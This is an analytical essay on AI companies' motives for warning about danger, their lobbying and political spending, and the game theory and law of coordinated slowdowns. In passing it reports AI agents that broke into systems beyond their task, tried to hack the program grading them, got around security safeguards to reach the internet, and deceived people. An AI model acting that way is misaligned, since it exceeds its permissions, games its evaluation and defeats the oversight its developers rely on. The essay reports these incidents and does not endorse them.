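Commercial interest shows most clearly in how companies present scores. Meta advertised the score of a Llama version that people couldn't download, and OpenAI opened Astra's launch with the more flattering of two results. Both scores were real, but the presentation gave too favourable an impression. Company leaders' forecasts also lean optimistic, but by less than most people assumed. Sceptics with nothing to sell made larger errors in the other direction.

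Companies can also benefit from understating what their models can do. A model judged less capable may need fewer safeguards, and a lab that has found a way to speed up its research has good reason not to tell its competitors. No public case of deliberate understatement is as clear as the overstatement of Llama 4, but outsiders discovered that by downloading and testing the model, which they can't do with a model the company hasn't released.

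## What firms say about danger, and why

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Few industries talk about their own products this way. Some people take the warnings at face value. Others think the companies use them to advertise how powerful their models are, to encourage rules that would hurt competitors more, or to protect themselves from blame if something goes wrong.

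A company, or even one person, can have more than one of these motives, but each predicts different behaviour.

| Main motive | Spending | Lobbying | Private remarks | When warnings become costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Pays for safety work that customers never see | Supports rules that bind the company itself | At least as worried as in public | Accepts some loss of money or position |
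| Advertising | Pays for safety work that makes good publicity | Likes rules in general but resists specific ones | Calmer than in public | Stops once customers or investors take fright |
| Burdening rivals | Pays for political campaigns | Supports rules that are harder on small or open-weight developers | Interested in whom a rule would hurt | Continues while the rules still look useful |
| Protection from blame | Pays for paperwork and disclosure | Seeks limits on liability | Careful about what goes into writing | Makes its warnings vaguer |

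The wish to avoid blame explains the long list of risks in Anthropic's share prospectus better than it explains what the company's staff say. A general warning can help in court, because customers can't easily claim that nobody told them. But a company that admits to a specific danger and carries on may look worse to a jury. Legal caution is therefore unlikely to explain a September 2026 post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

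### Warnings before there was much to sell

Several founders were worried about AI long before they had products. In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg of DeepMind called AI his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Dario Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, when he worked at Google. They didn't invent the concern to sell chatbots, though they could have found commercial uses for it later.

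OpenAI first acted on such worries in public in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce spam or fake news. It released four sizes over nine months, ending with the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt, and it did bring OpenAI a lot of attention a month before the company set up its for-profit arm. But OpenAI couldn't have known in advance that GPT-2 wouldn't cause the harm it feared, and releasing a model in stages is a reasonable way to find out.

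By 2023 the companies had products and were warning of much greater dangers. In May, Altman told a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke licences. A public statement warning of the risk of human extinction from AI followed two weeks later. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, an academic, so people with no model to sell shared the concern.

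### Rivalry with China, then new alarm

The emphasis changed after Donald Trump returned to office. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws and pointed to DeepSeek as a reason to hurry. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership, which is hard to reconcile with the licensing he had asked for in 2023.

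Anthropic adapted its language too. That December, it sent its head of national security to the Senate with testimony titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that Amodei visited Washington the same week to repair relations with the administration and stressed the importance of America and its allies winning the AI race. But Anthropic kept its policy requests, and still asked for strict export controls and mandatory transparency when it welcomed the administration's plan for faster data-centre construction.

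At the start of 2026, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers, which journalists read as both a warning and a sales pitch. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called it as much "a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, but did not doubt that Amodei meant it. Kahn pointed out that businesses like the reliability that comes with Anthropic's safety work. Quartz was harsher, saying that Amodei was standing in the trap he described and "collecting revenue".

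Some disclosures can serve as both a warning and an advertisement. In June, Anthropic warned that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself, and disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added in May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. That figure might frighten a legislator and persuade a software company to buy Claude. Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus the same month.

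The warnings of late summer were harder to use as advertising. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Berkowitz reports that on 12 September Amodei wrote that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet in as little as six months. Warnings rarely include a date, and people will be able to judge this one by March 2027.

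These statements annoyed the US and Chinese governments. Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed "very negative forces" for the opposition to AI, while Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

### Meta, Musk and Nvidia

Meta's best-known scientist, Yann LeCun, called fears of AI taking over "preposterous" in 2023, when the company was giving its models away. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Less than a year later, Meta released Muse Spark without downloadable weights.

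Elon Musk has warned about AI since at least 2014. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month. This may have been hypocrisy, or he may have wanted a pause but not expected to get one.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has mostly argued that talk of doom is harmful. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about AI, and accused him of believing AI is so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying this. Huang has a clear commercial interest in the dispute, because Anthropic campaigns for the export controls that keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

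Each company's opinion about danger suits its business, but either could have shaped the other. Anthropic's founders, for example, feared AI before they built a business that suited people with that fear.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The best-documented gap between a company's public statements and its lobbying comes from the EU. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on records of OpenAI's dealings with the European Commission over the AI Act, obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The draft law put strict duties on "high-risk" systems. In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 didn't belong in that class.

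OpenAI also opposed an amendment to the EU's AI Act that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left it out and gave large models a shorter list of duties instead. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summed up OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate".

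The documents are damaging, but less than the headline makes them sound. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman asked for licensing, and it is consistent to think that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that later models won't be. OpenAI also told Perrigo that officials had asked for its views. Altman's behaviour in May 2023 is harder to excuse. Days after asking the Senate for regulation, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act, then withdrew the threat.

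### Three state laws

American states have offered a more direct test by writing specific rules that the companies had to respond to. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The governor vetoed it in 2024. In 2025 California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act, both milder laws on safety and incident reports.

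| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Criticised an early version, later supported it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules | Did not endorse it, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules | Welcomed it at signing and asked for a federal law |
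| Google and Meta | Opposed it | Did not endorse it before it passed | Did not endorse it before it passed |
| Musk | Supported it | No prominent position | No prominent position |

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits the advertising explanation well. The bill was milder than the licensing Altman had requested, since it didn't require companies to get permission before releasing a model. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, which is reasonable in principle, but Congress wasn't close to passing any.

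Anthropic's record is better, with some qualifications. Its changes to SB 1047 included removing the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm occurred. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei counts RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, although in June 2025 his co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. In the same essay, though, Amodei asks for much more than any of these laws require. He wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model.

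Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would have covered xAI, which is some evidence of belief.

### Rival political funds

In August 2025 a group called Leading the Future set up a network of super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited sums on US elections. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, followed within months.

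| Network | Main known donors | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI, at least $25 million | More than $140 million by April 2026 |
| Public First | Anthropic, $20 million; Dario Amodei, $1 million; undisclosed donors, $30 million | Nearly $50 million by February 2026 |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million in two committees that had barely spent any of it |

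The total for Leading the Future comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and the total for Public First comes from Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The figures for Meta and Brockman come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker based partly on official filings, so they may be a little less reliable.

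The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that they spent more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, about two-fifths of the two networks' primary spending. Neither side gained much, because Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

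AI funds spent $79 million on congressional races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the AI and cryptocurrency industries' money in competitive races went to losing candidates. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

OpenAI's president, Brockman, paid for a campaign against Bores, an author of a law that OpenAI had welcomed. Brockman gave the money personally, and he may sincerely prefer national rules. Still, legislators can reasonably take into account that OpenAI asks for regulation while its president funds the main opponents of the regulators. Bores, who is not neutral because the campaign targeted him, wrote in September that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

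Anthropic donated money in support of its public position, which it would have reason to do whether it believed that position or wanted to burden rivals. The company also barred any use of its donation for elections, according to Sledge, but the donation could still free up other money for candidates. If a group has $20 million that it can't spend on elections and $30 million that it can, it can pay for its research and advertising out of the $20 million and save the $30 million for candidates.

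### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon officials said they had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW, but they would not accept a supplier's conditions.

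Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 February Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede". The Pentagon stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left the military a lot of freedom. The military still got AI models, so Anthropic's refusal mostly moved the business to a competitor.

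The label also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. A judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

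Anthropic's direct loss from the Pentagon contract was small. Spread over two years, the contract was worth $100 million a year, about 1% of the company's run-rate revenue at the start of 2026, and that revenue more than tripled during the quarter of the dispute. But Amodei couldn't have known in February how far the government would go or how many contractors would leave. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will risk money and political favour for a principle, but weaker evidence that it means its warnings about extinction, because the dispute was over what governments should do with AI, and standing up to the Pentagon may have pleased some customers and staff.

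Anthropic has made at least one other sacrifice that customers rarely see. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic gives up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, but he gave no figure.

### What staff say, and what they could say

Most of what has leaked suggests that people inside the companies are more worried than their bosses sound in speeches. We would expect the opposite if the warnings were mainly advertising. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several feared that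 executives would put profit first.

Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Six days later it announced its pause on general releases. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its own releases.

According to Fortune (2026), the safety researcher Samuel Marks said that senior staff tend to be more worried than junior ones. In his account, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals keep the companies going anyway. Marks and the people who spoke to Mills aren't a random sample, because worried employees have more reason to talk to reporters. Those who own shares might also benefit from stories about models too powerful to release. A confidential survey of all staff would be much better evidence.

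A person who resigns gives up a job, which makes a resignation more convincing than a leak. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, writing that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but said Anthropic was trying its best. According to Digital Market Reports (2026), by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI said that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

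In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to disparage the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and said the shares were most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the clause, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. Two months later, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained a non-disparagement clause, and it dropped the practice.

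Silence from OpenAI's former staff before 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content. A similar doubt arose about current staff in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026). The three disputed this. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job.

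Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. OpenAI needs to be able to discipline people who leak secrets, but a company could also use a rule against leaks against people it finds inconvenient. Whatever OpenAI intended, the researchers' colleagues now have a reason to be careful.

OpenAI's spending on safety has also sometimes been inconsistent with its warnings. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported the following year that the team never received close to that amount, and OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders resigned. In February 2026 the company also disbanded its mission alignment team, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Its costly delays in August and September 2026 were more consistent with its warnings.

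### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature" in an essay, 404 Media reported. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied in a post that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

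The charge can be true even if no one is lying, because rules with fixed costs favour large companies whatever the rule-makers intended. A safety rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million, but only 0.4% of the $4.5 billion that Anthropic earned in 2025.

Amodei's 2026 proposals would strengthen the effect. If approval took six months, an established company could keep selling last year's model, while a newcomer would have nothing to sell. A power to reverse releases would be worse for developers of open-weight models, who can't recall them. Those developers are also the main reason the established companies can't charge more, so a company that sincerely fears open-weight models could still profit greatly from a law that stopped them.

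In September 2026, after leaving the government, Sacks wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic really believed in slowing down, they should do it without waiting for a law. If they didn't slow down, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

Anthropic's supporters can answer much of this. SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei says that Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption and that start-ups are among its most important customers. Anthropic's main competitors are also bigger than start-ups. The same $20 million rule would cost Google's parent, Alphabet, about 0.005% of its revenue, so the burden relative to revenue would be almost ninety times heavier for Anthropic. Regulatory capture also usually requires friendly officials, and Anthropic spent 2026 in court against the US government.

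The exemption is only a partial defence, since a start-up that becomes a serious rival will outgrow it. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has interests of his own. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called Sacks's charge a convenient line for people who want faster development.

The companies usually answer Sacks's challenge by saying that a careful firm that slowed down alone would lose the lead to a careless one. That is a real problem, as the race models show, but an insincere company would give the same answer. What they do when no law requires it is more informative. OpenAI delayed some training in August and shelved a finished model in September, and Anthropic paused general releases in November, so both have partly met the challenge. Anthropic had given the louder warnings but acted later. On 14 August it said its most capable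 models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

People who study AI policy tend to worry about the opposite kind of capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, who were mainly concerned that companies would use their influence to get weak rules or none. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, and thirteen described direct lobbying. OpenAI's work in Brussels and Leading the Future's campaign fit that pattern better than the one Sacks described.

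However, interviews record opinions, and the rest of the evidence on motives is mostly anecdotal. The best-known statements are the most alarming ones, and reporters learn of lobbying when somebody leaks or requests the documents. A stronger study would collect everything each company said about danger over several years and have readers score it without knowing who said it or when. Researchers could then check whether the scores rose before funding rounds and product launches, which would suggest advertising, or after incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which would suggest belief.

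## Whether rival firms can agree to slow down

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a competitor, so most proposals for slowing AI call for several companies to slow down together. Each company would then have a reason to cheat on the agreement. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, where the outcome depends heavily on whether the players play once or repeatedly.

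Suppose two companies decide every few months whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both race, each earns 1. If one races while the other holds back, the one that races earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If they made this choice only once, each would earn more by racing, whatever the other did.

If they keep playing, a company that cheats has to live with the response. Suppose each company holds back until the other races, and then races forever. Let δ be the weight a company gives to the next period compared with the present one. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), while racing now is worth 5 once and 1 in every later period, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

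δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If the other company takes four periods to notice, the cheater earns 5 four times before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, so δ has to be at least 0.84. This weight on the next period reflects both the company's patience and the chance that the contest continues. A company that sees a 20% chance of the contest ending each period can't give the next period a weight above 0.8. It might keep an agreement if its rival would notice cheating immediately, but it would break one if cheating stayed hidden for four periods.

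An agreement is even harder to sustain if cheating could produce a decisive lead. Suppose racing alone for one period gives a company a chance q of getting so far ahead that it earns 5 forever. The weight it must put on future earnings for the agreement to hold rises to 0.5/(1 − q), which is 0.67 if q is 25%. If q is 50%, the necessary weight is 1, and even a very patient company would cheat. Some people want a slowdown because they think AI may soon improve itself, but the more firmly a company believes that, the more it expects to gain by cheating.

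Companies could catch some cheating on a slowdown agreement from outside. A training run on 100,000 H100s draws about 145 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But somebody has to look inside the company to tell whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers, because the data centre looks much the same either way. Inspectors would also need inside access to find a discovery that makes the next training run more efficient, since it barely shows from outside.

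### Promises before 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety, and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

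OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor qualifies, and it has not publicly invoked the promise. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate, but in 2026 OpenAI was trying to overtake it in sales to businesses.

The Frontier Model Forum has operated for longer. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members compare testing methods, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, but none of this requires a member to delay training a model.

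### Amodei's three steps

Pacing means slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei proposed it on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed it the same day. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI since about the summer, and he was alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

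| Step | Who has to act | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Let outside evaluators work inside each company | Each company | Anthropic and OpenAI had both started |
| Agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments | A voluntary accord on controls and audits, with no limit on speed |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The US and other democracies | A US–China hotline for reporting incidents |

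Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the dangers of those models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models deceive people and break into systems, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

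This is a sensible reply to people who ask what a pause is for, but someone could use the same argument every year to put off slowing down, since next year's models will presumably teach researchers even more. Amodei avoids this problem by pointing to a deadline. He warns that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Critics objected more to who would be in charge of a slowdown. Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should police itself. In a newsletter, Karpf added that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Altman had delayed OpenAI's share sale, citing safety work. Trent (2026) suspected in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing frontier development would mainly protect the companies already at the frontier.

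### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now prefers for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

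The two-page document commits each company to four layers of checks. The webindia123 article *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its wording.

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from breaking into systems.
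2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The requirement about break-ins responds to recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude entered other organisations' systems without permission.

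These commitments do not slow any company down. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is nearly the opposite of a joint limit. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord also does little to help competitors trust each other. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the reported text doesn't require them to publish anything, so OpenAI might not learn whether Meta was cheating on a slowdown even if Meta's audit were perfect. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder also has enough votes to replace the board.

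Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal duties, though the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. The government had taken a similar approach in August, when it agreed with the large developers on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

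### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

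*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This may matter more than the six-week delay itself, because the delay would not make anyone safer if the time went unused.

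Six weeks is short compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's capabilities index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, and a lead that small probably means little. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would cost almost nothing, or they may have been reacting to something else, such as the rumours that spread the same weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption.

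*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Each company made its decision alone, but the delays could help them cooperate. In a repeated game, a company can show that it is willing to slow down and then see whether its competitors do the same. Anthropic's rivals have until about January to respond before Anthropic has to decide whether to continue.

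### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

Amodei's November essay also outlined a law based on five principles. Companies would assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and evaluators would work inside each company. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. The last principle, pacing the frontier, would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

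The law would set a minimum. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

The most original part of the proposal is a speed limit, under which a company that finished a significantly more powerful model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if each had to wait for the previous one.

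| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait between model generations makes little difference while models take months to build. It would matter much more if AI cut the build time to a few days, when people would most need time to check the results. A 90-day wait would limit developers to about four generations a year, however fast research became.

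The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. A company could also save up its improvements and make fewer, larger jumps, since the rule limits the number of generations but not the size of each. Someone also has to decide which models the rule covers. Anthropic's version covers those that advance the frontier, and for now Anthropic decides which ones do.

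Many of Anthropic's critics want something stricter. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco office called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

### OpenAI's two principles

Later the same day, OpenAI published its own proposals in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Brockman describe competition as a source of progress and choice that also helps prevent a concentration of power, but they want limits too. Their two principles, quoted in Downes (2026), are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each new capability threshold.

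Altman said separately that the limits could rise as people gain confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grow (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a limit that rises only after a company proves its safeguards work would still slow a careless company. But OpenAI would have to specify how much smarter than people AI can be and who sets that limit.

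Downes notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as a way to measure progress. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Researchers can calculate perplexity precisely and with little compute, which is useful for a rule. But perplexity alone is a poor measure of danger, because two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what they can do after reinforcement learning.

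### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could help detect cheating sooner. In the earlier example, this would lower the weight that firms must place on the future from 0.84 towards 0.5. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing.

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six employees of the nonprofit METR have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

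OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A long delay would defeat the purpose of showing competitors that OpenAI is keeping an agreement, if that is the aim.

METR now works inside both companies and could tell each whether the other was keeping to a limit without passing on trade secrets, much as an auditor can confirm that a firm is solvent without publishing its customer list. Neither company has announced such an arrangement, and METR would need permission to check the same things at both.

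Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside large banks on behalf of regulators. Karpf objects that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine companies, and it needs their consent for access. It also needs their staff to feel free to talk. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October says the company objected to how he communicated with METR.

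In the repeated game, competitors punish a cheater by going back to racing, so an agreement can work without fines. But that punishment also hurts the public, since the agreement was meant to prevent the race. A regulator that always caught cheaters and fined them 2 would reduce the reward for racing alone from 5 to 3, which equals the reward for holding back. No company would then gain by cheating, so competitors would not have to resume racing to enforce the agreement.

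### What is legally binding

Most of the commitments that would slow a company down are ones it can drop whenever it likes.

| Commitment or law | Does it limit speed? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Nobody |
| Anthropic's training delay | Yes, for one model | Nobody |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slightly | Nobody, for now |
| OpenAI's two principles | Not until somebody sets the limits | Nobody |
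| California's SB 53 | No | The state's attorney general |
| EU AI Act | No | The European Commission |

California's law could make some voluntary promises enforceable. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so if Anthropic put its 14-day wait in its framework, the attorney general could sue the company for breaking it. Anthropic could still change the framework, as long as it published the new version and explained why. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

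As a listed company, Anthropic can't lie to investors about its plans, but it could honestly announce a delay in November and then cancel it in December.

### Why antitrust law gets in the way

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as automatically unlawful, including agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output. A plaintiff has to prove only that the companies made such an agreement, and the companies can't defend it by showing that it had benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

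A shared method for testing whether models can help build weapons would almost certainly be weighed this way. An agreement to train models more slowly is legally riskier, because it could look like a restriction on output. In 1969 the US government sued the large car makers for agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled by promising to stop. Their agreement made cars worse for the public, whereas slower training is meant to make models safer, but both involve competitors agreeing to improve a product more slowly.

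An agreement among AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court replied that companies can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that anyone who believes this should ask Congress to change the law. The argument for slowing down is similar, because it holds that competition pushes companies to develop AI unsafely.

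The law allows the companies to lobby together for legislation that would slow all of them. Each can also slow down by itself, even in the hope that others will follow. But they would risk breaking the law if they promised each other to slow down, although such a promise would make a slowdown easiest to keep.

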